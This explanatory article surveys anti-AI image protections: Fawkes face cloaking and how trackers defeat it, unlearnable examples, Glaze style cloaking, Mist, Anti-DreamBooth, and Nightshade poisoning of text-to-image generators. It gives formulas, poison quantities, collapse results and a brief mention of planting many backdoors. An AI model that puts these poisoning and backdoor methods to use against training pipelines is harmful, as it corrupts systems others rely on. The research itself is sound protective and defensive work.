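Fawkes teaches a model something false about a person. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make photos teach it nothing. A picture whose loss is already close to zero hardly changes a model's parameters during training, so Huang and colleagues look for perturbations that *lower* the loss:

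minimise over θ: E[ min over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The program trains a network for a few steps, uses PGD to move each picture's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed pictures. A variant applies the same perturbation to every picture in a class. The model then learns to recognise the perturbation instead of the objects.

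Perturbing every CIFAR-10 training picture individually, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, reduced a network's accuracy on clean test pictures from about 95% to 19.93%. The effect almost vanished when some of the training pictures were clean, as the table shows.

| Share of pictures perturbed | Accuracy after training on all pictures | Accuracy after training on the clean ones only |
|---|---|---|
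| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

This fails to ruin the model, but it is closer to a success for someone who only wants to keep their own pictures from being useful, since the perturbed pictures added at most 2.6 percentage points.

The team also ran a test on faces, perturbing every photo of 50 people in a training set of 10,575 people. The trained model recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photos of them showed the same person, because it had learned a good feature extractor from the other 10,525 people. A tracker who compares features could therefore still use the photos.

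Wenger and colleagues' survey distinguishes unlearnable examples from Fawkes mainly by which part of the recognition system each disrupts. Unlearnable examples interfere with the training of the feature extractor, which may use millions of faces, so one person's photos have little influence. Fawkes interferes with the reference database, where the tracker stores the features of named people, so one person can affect their own entry without anyone's help.

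Later researchers improved the perturbations and found ways to defeat them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) used ordinary adversarial examples aimed at a wrong class. In the same face test with the same budget, these cut recognition of the protected people to 8%. The likely reason is the effect Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated with cats labelled as deer.

Adversarial training weakens the protection considerably. Huang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 data to about 79%, and that standard alterations to the pictures during training could raise it to 58.51%. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) argues that a developer can turn such data back into "learnable examples", while *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) seeks guarantees that would hold whatever the developer tries. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable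 Data* (2025), researchers have extended the idea to text, music and medical images.

### Training on cloaked photos

The most damaging tests of Fawkes came from Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They point out that a user must choose a cloak before posting a photo and cannot change it once somebody has copied the photo, so the tracker always acts after the user. *Oriole* (2021) had already warned that Fawkes might be at risk from an opponent with full knowledge of its model, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues needed only to be able to run the public software.

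The team used FaceScrub, which has more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one celebrity cloaked all of their training photos and the other 529 cloaked none. The tracker labeled each new photo with the name of the person in the closest photo in feature space. They tested the original Fawkes from July 2020 (version 0.3), an update from April 2021 (version 1.0), and LowKey, a similar tool from another group.

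Before the tracker adapted, all three tools worked against an ordinary extractor trained on WebFace. The tracker misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

1. It took the photos of 265 other celebrities and ran them through the cloaking tools.
2. It fine-tuned the extractor on both versions of these photos, with the same name on each, so that the extractor learned to give a face similar features with and without a cloak.
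3. It used the new extractor on everybody's photos, including those of users whose cloaks it had never trained on.

After the fine-tuning, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This training is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker can respond to the finished model. It took 500 steps of 32 photos each, and a tracker would need to do it only once for all users of a tool. A tracker could even do it by accident, by training on people who have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online.

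The team also used the software to train a detector. After training on photos of 25 people, it found 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, with almost no false alarms. A tracker could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any uncloaked ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the police might take an interest in people who cloak their photos.

Adding a secret random element to each user's cloaks might prevent this kind of training, but nobody had designed a tool that did this. The random element would not help against a tracker who waits for a better extractor.

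### Waiting for a better model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also tested extractors whose developers had made no effort to resist cloaks. Version 0.3 of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for the WebFace extractor, which Fawkes uses to compute its cloaks. Version 1.0 caused errors on 100% of photos with the newer extractor it targeted and worked against several older ones, but failed against MagFace, an extractor from March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but did much worse against a version of CLIP that the team had fine-tuned on faces. The error rate there was 16%, about twice the rate for unprotected photos.

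These results conflict with the near-perfect transfer in the Fawkes paper, which may be partly because the trackers matched faces differently. Shan and colleagues' tracker trained a last layer. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did the same, Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% when the tracker looked for the closest photo. Large recognition systems usually match photos directly, so the lower figures are more relevant to a company like Clearview.

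The face results are weaker evidence about the effect of time than the paper suggests. MagFace came out a month before version 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so the cloaks failed on different models, but not necessarily later ones. A separate experiment on ImageNet tests this better. The team computed adversarial examples on four networks available in 2015. These reduced the accuracy of a network from December 2015 to 8%, while a network from 2020 still scored 57%, down from 83% on clean pictures.

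Updating Fawkes does not restore protection for photos already online. Version 1.0 cloaks on their own completely defeated one extractor. But when half of a user's photos had version 0.3 cloaks and half had version 1.0 cloaks, the same extractor was wrong only 6% of the time, because the old photos were enough to identify the user.

A single uncloaked photo also sharply reduced protection, since a tracker who looks for the closest match needs only one good match. Most people had uncloaked photos online before Fawkes existed, so a tracker could ignore everything posted after July 2020 and match new pictures against the older ones. This could work for years because faces change slowly.

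A tracker can also resist cloaks without giving up accuracy by running its most accurate model first and using a robust one only when the first finds no confident match. In the team's tests, this kept accuracy on ordinary users at least as high as MagFace's and still identified most cloaked users.

The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photos with only one cloaked user at a time, which may have made the tracker's task easier. But they counted only the top match as a success, and police officers may accept a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive facial recognition. They also worry that Fawkes could leave some people worse off if they post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

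### The Fawkes team's response

The Fawkes paper had said that the system was not future-proof and that later methods might expose photos people had already cloaked. Wenger and Shan told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that there would always be a new model able to beat their latest cloak, but that "we're increasing the costs for an attacker". Wenger added that media coverage had inflated people's expectations of the tool. Zhao, quoted by UChicago CS, expected short-term countermeasures but thought such tools would remain important in the long run.

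The argument about cost holds to some extent for an amateur who downloads an old model and never updates it, but it is weak for a company that scrapes billions of photos, because the fine-tuning took few resources. Decoy accounts do not change this. Florian Tramèr, one of Radiya-Dixit's co-authors, told the Maroon that a tracker with access to Fawkes could train a model immune to it, with or without decoys. Tramèr was more optimistic about disguises worn in front of a camera, because people can wear a better one each time. The Fawkes paper had dismissed such disguises as conspicuous and easy to defeat by updating the model.

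In their survey, Wenger and colleagues accept most of the criticism. They cite Radiya-Dixit's paper and conclude that no existing tool gives lasting protection against facial recognition. They concede that a modern system needs only one clean photo of a person to recognize them, and mention that Clearview once identified a person from a faint reflection in a mirror. They still consider corrupting the reference database promising, but suggest that websites could do it better than individuals. A photo-sharing site could cloak every picture of a person, including those that other people upload, and could also make scraping harder.

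## Protecting an artist's style: Glaze

The simplest way to imitate an artist is to put the artist's name in a prompt. This works for the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski because the training data of popular generators includes many of Rutkowski's pictures with the name in the caption. It usually fails for artists with less work online, so a mimic fine-tunes a model on their work instead. About 20 works are enough, and in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning took an average of 18.3 minutes on a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016.

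1. The mimic downloads the artist's pictures.
2. A captioning program describes each picture in a short sentence, and the mimic adds the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh".
3. The mimic fine-tunes a public model such as Stable Diffusion on these pairs. Shan and colleagues used 3,000 training steps.
4. The mimic prompts the model for any subject "by" the artist.

The model already associates "mountain range" with mountains, so it learns to associate the new name mostly with the style the pictures share.

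In 2022 a Reddit user tuned an image model to imitate the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and published it. Websites soon offered to imitate artists as a service, or hosted models that their users had tuned to particular artists. Shan and colleagues showed working artists some originals beside imitations of them, and 77% called the imitations successful or very successful. Most independent artists find commissions by posting samples of their work, but mimics need those same samples to tune a model. Of the surveyed artists who posted work online, 53% expected to remove some of it or post less, and 55% of those thought this would significantly hurt their careers.

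### Why the Fawkes method fails for art

Shan's group adapted Fawkes, their existing cloaking tool, to protect artists' styles. They replaced its face-recognition feature extractor with one from an image generator and used a random work by another artist as the target. Artists judged this protection successful in only 41.0% of their ratings. Two other cloaking tools, LowKey and PhotoGuard, did worse.

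A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, because the model only has to tell people apart. A generator's image encoder has to keep enough information for the decoder to rebuild the whole picture, so its features also record objects, positions and colours. If an artist's watercolour shows a mountain and the target is a cubist portrait, much of the difference between their features comes from the subject. A cloak that moves the mountain's features towards the portrait's therefore wastes most of its perturbation budget on changing the subject rather than the style.

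Suppose the two pictures differ by 12 units in content and 5 in style, so the straight-line distance between them is 13, and the cloak can move the original by at most 2.6 units. Moving it straight towards the portrait changes the style by only 2.6 × 5/13, or 1 unit. If the target were the same mountain in a cubist style, the cloak could change the style by all 2.6 units.

Nobody knows how to pick out the features that encode style, and these features probably differ between styles. Impressionism, for example, may depend more on colour and cubism more on shape. Glaze avoids the problem by making a suitable target picture for each artwork.

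### How Glaze computes a cloak

1. Glaze chooses a target style. In the original evaluation it had 1,119 candidates, such as "Impressionism painting by Monet". It averages the features of a few pictures in each style and measures how far each average is from that of the artist's own work. It then picks at random among the candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A style too close to the artist's own might make no visible difference to an imitation.
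2. A style-transfer program repaints a copy of the artwork in the target style, keeping the subject and layout similar. Stable Diffusion can do this itself.
3. Glaze searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

   ‖h(x + δ) − h(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max( LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0 )

4. The artist posts x + δ and keeps the original and the repainted copy private.

Here x is the artwork, h is the feature extractor, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is the repainted copy. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look by comparing a neural network's internal responses to them, and p is the largest difference allowed. The second term, weighted by α, penalises only changes beyond this limit, as in Fawkes. The main difference from Fawkes is the target. The search takes 500 steps, or about 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

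The generator processes the cloaked mountain much as it would the repainted one. The captioning program still describes the cloaked image correctly, because the cloak leaves the content mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning then associates the artist's name with the target style.

The cloak seldom moves the features all the way to the target. A cloak against face recognition can fail for this reason, because the system returns a single name and a small shift may not change it. A generator's output varies continuously, so even a small shift changes the picture. Shan and colleagues expect partial shifts to produce awkward blends, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait, that are useless to a mimic.

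### The evaluation

The team imitated four working artists and 195 historical painters. The working artists each supplied 26 to 34 private works, and the team used 30 works by each historical painter. The team fine-tuned models on 80% of each artist's works and used captions from the rest as prompts.

Members of the artist community rated imitations of 13 of these artists. The first survey had 1,156 participants, and 151 of them took a longer second one. For each case, a participant saw four imitations next to four originals and rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful". The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, except for the commercial service, whose model is unknown. The cloaks had a budget of p = 0.05.

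| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No cloak, working artists | 4.6% |
| All works cloaked, working artists | 94.3% |
| All works cloaked, historical painters | 93.3% |
| Commercial imitation service, working artists | 92.5% |
| Artist and mimic use different extractors | above 90.2% |
| Only a quarter of the works cloaked | 87.2% |
| Mimic adds noise to the works or compresses them | above 87.4% |
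| Mimic does this and then repairs the output | above 85.3% |
| Mimic retrains the feature extractor | above 88.7% |

In the last test, the mimic trained the extractor to ignore cloaks, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did against Fawkes. This made the cloaks less effective, but it also changed the features that the rest of the generator relied on. The mimic had to retrain the other parts to match, and the pictures got worse. A company building a new generator might avoid that loss by training a resistant extractor first, but the experiment did not test this.

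Glaze's result for partly cloaked work looks much better than Fawkes's, which lost most of its protection when even a small share of a user's photos were uncloaked. However, Glaze's result depends on the mimic using every picture. A training set in these experiments usually had 21 to 27 works, so with a quarter cloaked, 16 to 20 would be clean. A mimic needs roughly that many, so one who could tell which were clean could discard the others.

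Shan and colleagues tested whether a mimic could use a detector to pick out cloaked works. The detector found fewer than 53% of them, and fewer than 65% of the works it flagged were cloaked. It needed 20 works known to be uncloaked to learn from, and a mimic who has those can simply fine-tune on them. A mimic can also go by date, since anything posted before Glaze came out in March 2023 is uncloaked. Shan and colleagues concede that mimics can copy established artists from their older work. Newer artists are better protected. More than 40% of artists with work already online expected to add over 25% more within a year, and 81% of artists said their style had changed during their career.

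Artists also had to accept the visible effect of the cloak. Participants compared originals with cloaked versions and said whether they would post the cloaked one on their own website. More than 92% were willing at p = 0.05, and 32.8% were still willing at p = 0.2, where the changes are easy to see. Many already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies. Raising the budget from p = 0.05 to p = 0.2 increased the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%. The Chicago team, which calls itself the Glaze Project, warns that cloaks show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they are more visible on a cartoon than on an oil painting.

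### Who judges an imitation

Style has no agreed measure, so Shan and colleagues treated artists' opinions as the only reliable test. Artists know what to look for, but the participants were recruited through professional networks, were mostly worried about AI, and knew they were rating a protective tool. The 4.6% for uncloaked work shows that they did not simply approve of everything. A more serious problem is that artists may be harder to fool than people who buy art. Several said they could see differences between originals and imitations that the public would probably miss. The surveys did not test whether an imitation that artists reject might still satisfy a client.

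The ratings also depend on image quality as well as style. Shan and colleagues repeated the experiment with DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator. Even without a cloak, 31.9% of ratings for the working artists counted as successful protection, which must reflect DALL·E-mega's poor imitations. Poor image quality also raises Glaze's success rate in the tests of countermeasures. Models trained on noisy pictures produce noisy pictures, and the artists counted those as successful protection. This is reasonable, since a mimic has little use for an ugly copy. But Glaze's success rate could fall as image-repair tools improve, even if nobody finds a better way to remove the cloak.

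Automatic scoring is cheaper, so the team used it for all 199 artists. CLIP, which matches pictures to text, ranked 40 genres by how well they fit each imitation, and protection counted as successful if the artist's own genre was not among the top three. By this measure, Glaze succeeded 96.4% of the time for the working artists. But a genre is much broader than one person's style. A picture could move from "impressionism" to "cubism" and keep the artist's recognisable brushwork, or stay impressionist and look nothing like the artist's work. The measure also ignores quality, and DALL·E-mega's uncloaked imitations had a protection success rate of only 6.4%.

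After release, the Glaze Project found a related problem in WebGlaze, a free online version launched in August 2023. WebGlaze used a CLIP score to check whether each cloak was strong enough. The score measured whether the new style was present but not how much of the artist's own style remained, so some artists had received weaker protection than the check indicated. The team removed the check that autumn and set the strength for each broad type of style by looking at the results of full imitation tests.

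A mimic can also generate many pictures and keep the best. Shan and colleagues generated 100 for each prompt and used CLIP to look for any in the artist's genre. They found at least one such picture in 4.3% of cases, and raters still judged these pictures to be failed imitations over 94.1% of the time. The search was limited by how well CLIP identifies style, and a person choosing by eye might do better.

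### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Glaze attacks the image encoder. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, instead attack the denoiser, the network that fine-tuning changes. Their tool protects photographs of people from anyone who wants to make fake pictures of them with DreamBooth. It looks for a perturbation that makes the denoiser's task as hard as possible:

maximise over allowed δ: E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

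This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, where zₜ now comes from the perturbed photo. The caption is c, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise ε. The tool uses PGD to increase this loss.

The mimic changes the denoiser by fine-tuning it on the perturbed photos, so a perturbation computed for the original model may stop working. Van Le and colleagues offer two remedies. The first fine-tunes a stand-in model on clean photos of the person and computes all the perturbations on that model. The second keeps updating the stand-in. In each round, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the stand-in on clean photos, uses the copy to improve the perturbations, and then trains the stand-in itself on the perturbed photos, as the mimic would. DreamBooth models trained on the protected photos produced faces with obvious defects. Any damage that makes a fake unusable is enough, so the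 tool does not need to isolate style.

Mist can attack either part. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, call an attack on the denoiser's loss "semantic" and an attack on the encoder "textural". The textural attack moves the picture's latent towards that of a fixed target image, by default a dense pattern made from the word "MIST". The default mode combines the two:

maximise over allowed δ: w · E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ] − ‖h(y) − h(x + δ)‖

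where y is the target image, h is the encoder and w sets the balance. The perturbation may change each pixel by up to 17 brightness levels out of 255.

Liang and Wu tested the modes on Van Gogh paintings against DreamBooth and textual inversion. Textual inversion learns a new "word" for the style and leaves the model unchanged. The table shows precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, so a lower figure means better protection. In the "cropped" columns, the mimic first trimmed the edges of each picture and enlarged the rest.

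| Mode | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Encoder only | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Denoiser only | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Both (default) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Attacking the denoiser works best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged from when Mist computed the perturbation. DreamBooth changes the denoiser but normally not the encoder, so attacking the encoder works better against it, especially after cropping. Each figure comes from only 50 generated pictures. The results also varied irregularly with w. Liang and Wu think this may be because the two goals interfere with each other.

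Mist's encoder attack resembles the adapted version of Fawkes that failed to protect art, since both use an unrelated picture as the target. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Mist's designers chose a sharp, high-contrast target that fills the imitations with unwanted texture. A plain black target protected much less well. They also measured success by comparing pictures statistically, without asking artists whether the style was still recognisable.

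*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) reports that attacks on latent diffusion models work mostly through the encoder. It also reports that *lowering* the denoiser's loss can protect a picture by making imitations blurry, and that the resulting perturbation looks more natural. If the encoder is the main weakness, a cloak's success depends heavily on which encoder the mimic's model uses.

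### Video, versions and the generators of 2026

A mimic can also take training pictures from a film or animation. Cloaking each frame separately would be risky, because neighbouring frames are often almost identical. Averaging 25 such frames with unrelated cloaks would reduce the cloak to about a fifth of its strength and leave the picture nearly intact. A video tool would have to coordinate the cloaks across frames. VentureBeat reported in 2024, when Glaze 2 came out, that the team was planning a defence for video.

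The original Glaze used the extractor from Stable Diffusion. According to CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*, the second version was significantly more robust against Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL, a larger model in the same family. Version 2.1 followed in June 2024 with what the Glaze Project called short-term tweaks against a newly published method of removing cloaks. When it announced the current version, 2.2 for Windows, the Glaze Project mentioned support for newer graphics cards but no new target models.

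Glaze's protection against the generators of 2026 is therefore uncertain. A cloak made for an older encoder has to transfer to the new one. Cloaks transferred well in the original tests, but those tests covered only three extractors of two designs, trained on ImageNet or celebrity photographs. Newer generators with other encoders, such as *Lens*, are a harder test.

Imitating an artist's style may no longer require fine-tuning. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions Google's Nano Banana Pro, which can create new images from an uploaded one. A mimic could upload a painting and ask for another subject in the same style. Glaze's makers designed it to disrupt fine-tuning, and CG Channel quotes them as promising only "some protection" when a mimic uses a picture directly for style transfer.

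Glaze also cannot remove a style that a model has already learned. The Glaze Project says that it has less effect, or none, on styles already in base models such as SDXL or SD3, including impressionism and popular kinds of anime. Artists whose styles are not yet in the base models have the most to gain from it. The evidence that Glaze works is strongest when the mimic fine-tunes an older version of Stable Diffusion.

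## Corrupting what a prompt produces: Nightshade

Glaze works against a mimic who fine-tunes a model on one artist's pictures. Nightshade, a separate tool from Shan's group, works against whoever trains the base model. Nightshade's users might post pictures of dogs that cause a model trained on them to draw a cat for anyone whose prompt mentions a dog. Glaze is designed for cases where most of the mimic's training pictures carry cloaks, but Nightshade has to work when almost all the training data is clean.

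### Concept sparsity

The argument that Shan and colleagues make for Nightshade runs as follows.

1. A generator learns what a dog looks like mostly from pictures whose captions mention dogs or something closely related.
2. Even a huge dataset contains few such pictures for any one concept. They call this concept sparsity.
3. To change what the word "dog" produces, poison only has to outweigh those pictures, not the whole dataset.
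4. Ordinary internet users can therefore post enough poison to corrupt a concept.

The Nightshade paper measures concept sparsity, or how few pictures are associated with each concept, in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-picture subset of the captioned LAION collection. It counts every noun in the captions as a concept. Over 92% of the concepts each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. "Dog" appears with 0.1%.

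Counting single words understates how much clean data a concept has, because a model learns about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy" too. So the team also counted pictures captioned with related words, defined as words whose CLIP text features are about as close together as those of synonyms. By this count, over 92% of concepts still have less than 0.2% of the pictures each. The share for "alien" rises only from 0.0087% to 0.012%, but the share for "portrait" rises from 0.17% to 3.28%, or nearly 20 million pictures.

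To test whether poison can outweigh a concept's clean pictures, the team first simply mislabelled pictures, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 related clean pictures per target concept. With 500 mislabelled pictures, the model drew the wrong thing 77% of the time, rising to 92% with 1,000. Concepts with fewer related pictures were easier to corrupt, as the argument predicts. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture and an object only part of it.

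A program that compares pictures with their captions can easily find mislabelled images. The attack also needs many images, and because artists don't know which sites a company will scrape, only a fraction of what they post may reach the training set. A better attack has to get more effect from each image and keep the caption truthful.

### How Nightshade makes a poison image

A clean picture has a weak effect on what a model learns about its subject, because clean pictures vary so much that their parameter updates partly cancel. One picture captioned "dog" shows mostly a lawn, and another is a cartoon. Suppose a typical clean picture moves the model 0.02 units towards drawing dogs, and a poison image moves it one unit towards drawing cats. Then about 45 poison images would balance 2,260 clean ones. Nightshade tries to get this advantage by making all the poison images push the model in the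 same direction.

1. The user chooses a concept to attack, such as "dog", and an unrelated destination, such as "cat".
2. Nightshade takes a collection of real captioned pictures and uses a text encoder to find the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog". It picks the captions for the poison at random from these. The random choice prevents a defender from running the program and getting the same list.
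3. It asks a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. The results, called anchor images, are typical cats as generators draw them, so they resemble one another more than real photos of cats do.
4. For each chosen caption, it takes the real dog picture x that came with it and one anchor xᵃ, and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

   ‖h(x + δ) − h(xᵃ)‖² + α · max( LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0 )

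5. It pairs the perturbed picture with the original caption.

Here h is the generator's feature extractor and p is the perceptual budget, set to 0.07. The penalty term works as it does in Glaze. The search runs for 500 steps, which takes about 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card.

The result is clean-label poison, because a person sees a picture of a dog with a matching caption. But the generator's encoder turns the picture into features close to those of a cat, and the denoiser learns to link those features to the word "dog".

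Nightshade uses almost the same formula as Glaze, but it is meant to change the subject of the generated image, so its target is a different picture rather than a repainted copy of the original. When the team used Glaze to make poison for a base model, the attack needed 800 images, about as many as plain mislabelling.

### What the tests found

The team attacked four models. One was the model trained from scratch on a million pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the team updated them with 100,000 new pictures plus the poison. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 styles). For each concept they generated 1,000 pictures and used CLIP to judge whether each one showed the right concept. Pictures from the unpoisoned models failed this test less than 8% of the time. The team also asked 185 people to rate a sample.

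With 50 poison images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. About 100 were enough to make SDXL draw the destination concept fairly reliably. Even when a poisoned model drew the right object, it often drew it badly, for example by giving a dog six legs. People considered only 40% of the nominally correct pictures usable after 25 poison images, and only 20% after 50.

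The poison also affected longer prompts. On SDXL with 200 poison images, prompts such as "a dog in Amazon rainforest" or "a blue dog" failed about as often as "a photo of a dog".

Rewording the prompt does not help much either, because the damage spreads to related concepts. The table shows how often SDXL generated the wrong image for a concept, grouped by the distance between its text features and those of the poisoned concept.

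| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poison images | 300 poison images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's, so poisoning one concept leaves most others unaffected. But the distance between words does not capture every connection. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, even when the prompt didn't mention fantasy. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) independently found that poison spreads to untargeted prompts, depending on how similar the concepts are. This spread is a problem for the attacker in that research, who wants to go unnoticed, but it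 is useful to artists because a company can't fix "dog" by quietly replacing it with "big puppy".

Nightshade also worked when the poison images were made with a different model from the one under attack. With 200 poison images, it succeeded 72% to 90% of the time across different models, compared with 87% to 96% when the models matched. Poison made with SDXL transferred best. But all these models came from the same few years, and the same group was less optimistic about transfer in later research.

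### From test models to commercial ones

The team also measured how the amount of poison needed depends on the amount of clean data. They added clean images to the million-image training set and measured how many poison images were needed for a 90% success rate. That number rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, and averaged 2% of it. For a concept with 2,260 related images, 2% is about 45 poison images, or 0.0045% of a training set of one million. The main tests suggest that 45 is slightly too low, since 50 poison images gave a success rate of only 70% to 80%.

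The same rule gives much larger numbers for a commercial dataset. A concept related to 0.2% of 600 million pictures has 1.2 million clean pictures, so poisoning it would take 2% of that, or 24,000 images. "Alien" would take about 1,400 and "portrait" nearly 400,000. A single graphics card could produce 24,000 poison images in 26 days, so the harder part would be getting a company to scrape them all. More clean data weakens this poison, unlike in the backdoor experiments with 250 documents, because clean captions often mention the targeted concept, such as dogs.

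Roughly 100 poison images corrupted the three finished models when they were updated, which seems to contradict the 2% rule. The models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, and 2% of that is about 20,000. The likely reason so few were enough is that the update contained few clean pictures for each concept. In 100,000 random pictures, a word with a frequency of 0.04% appears about 40 times, so 100 poison images outnumber the clean ones. (The paper's appendix gives the size of the update as 50,000, which would make the attack easier still.) If a company updated its model with 100 million pictures, about 40,000 clean ones would involve the same word, and 100 poison images would make up only 0.25% of the total for that word.

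The experiments support the claim that poison competes mainly with clean pictures of related concepts in the current round of training. They do not show that 100 images would corrupt a commercial generator, because that figure applies to small updates. No model in these experiments was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, which would have been far too expensive. Even training on a million pictures took eight days per run on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

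The poison's effect lasts fairly well through further training. The team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on another 200,000 clean images. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

### When many concepts are poisoned at once

Two attacks on different concepts can coexist in a model. After the team poisoned "dog" towards cats and "fantasy art" towards impressionism, a prompt that mentioned both produced an impressionist cat. But with hundreds of attacks, the model fails on everything. The table shows the effect on image quality, measured by FID, with 100 poison images for each poisoned concept. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, so lower is better.

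| Concepts poisoned | SDXL, updated | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | 44.2 |

For comparison, AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, scores 35.5, and random noise scores 49.4. With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL also drew "a person" and "a seashell" badly, although neither was one of them.

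This takes far more poison than attacking one concept. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 poison images, a fifth of the total in an update with 100,000 clean images. The model trained from scratch is better evidence that a smaller share can do wide damage. With 500 concepts poisoned, poison made up less than 5% of its training data, and its FID was slightly worse than AttnGAN's.

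Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, with Shan among them, tried to explain the collapse. They treat training as the task of matching a map of captions to a map of pictures, and define a measure of how hard the training data makes this, called alignment difficulty:

AD = α · average of D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − α) · average of | D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ) |

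Here xᵢ is the list of features for picture i, yᵢ is the list for its caption, D is a distance, and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term is large when pictures do not match their captions. The second is large when two pictures are alike but their captions are not, or when the captions are alike but the pictures are not.

When an attacker poisons a single concept, the average hardly changes, so the model learns the false association as easily as a true one. Ding and colleagues proved, for an idealised dataset with clearly separated concepts, that an attacker can raise AD by poisoning more concepts. They conjecture that above some level of difficulty the model can't learn all the conflicting associations and instead learns a weighted average of them, such as a blend of a cat, a bus and a cake that doesn't depict anything. The theory can't predict that level.

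To test the theory, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 50,000 pictures, with 40 poison images per concept.

| Poison | Concepts poisoned | AD (α = 0.5) | Generated pictures that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.331 | 90% |
| Mislabelled | 100 | 0.349 | 65.4% |
| Mislabelled | 500 | 0.424 | 35.7% |
| Perturbed | 100 | 0.334 | 72.6% |
| Perturbed | 500 | 0.342 | 56.6% |

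Within each kind of poison, accuracy falls as AD rises. AD is less reliable for comparing the two kinds, since 500 perturbed concepts did more damage than 100 mislabelled ones despite a lower AD. Ding and colleagues compute AD with CLIP, which the perturbations barely affect, so AD probably underestimates the difficulty for the generator. The second term of the formula fell slightly as they poisoned more concepts, so the measured rise in AD came entirely from pictures that did not match their captions. The experiments therefore give little support to the part of the theory about relations between concepts.

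The damage spread to concepts that had not been poisoned. With 500 concepts poisoned, the model was right about 58.4% of the time for those concepts and 54.8% for the others. Its cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that the model links to a word, had turned into scattered noise even for unpoisoned words like "balloon". Ding and colleagues found no existing defence that could stop the collapse or repair the model efficiently, and they recommend going back to a copy saved before the attack.

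Someone who wants to plant many backdoors in a generator needs to keep the model from collapsing. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) builds on the same theory to do this. It attributes part of the instability to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention falls on the same regions of an image.

### Filtering the poison

Shan and colleagues also tested how a company might detect Nightshade images. They assumed that the company knew the method and generator used to make the poison, and they used 300 poison images per concept. They set each filter below to wrongly discard 10% of clean images, then measured how much of the poison it caught.

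| Filter | Poison caught | Fall in the attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| High training loss | 47% | under 5% |
| Poor match between picture and caption | 47% | under 4% |
| Unusual training gradients | under 32% | – |

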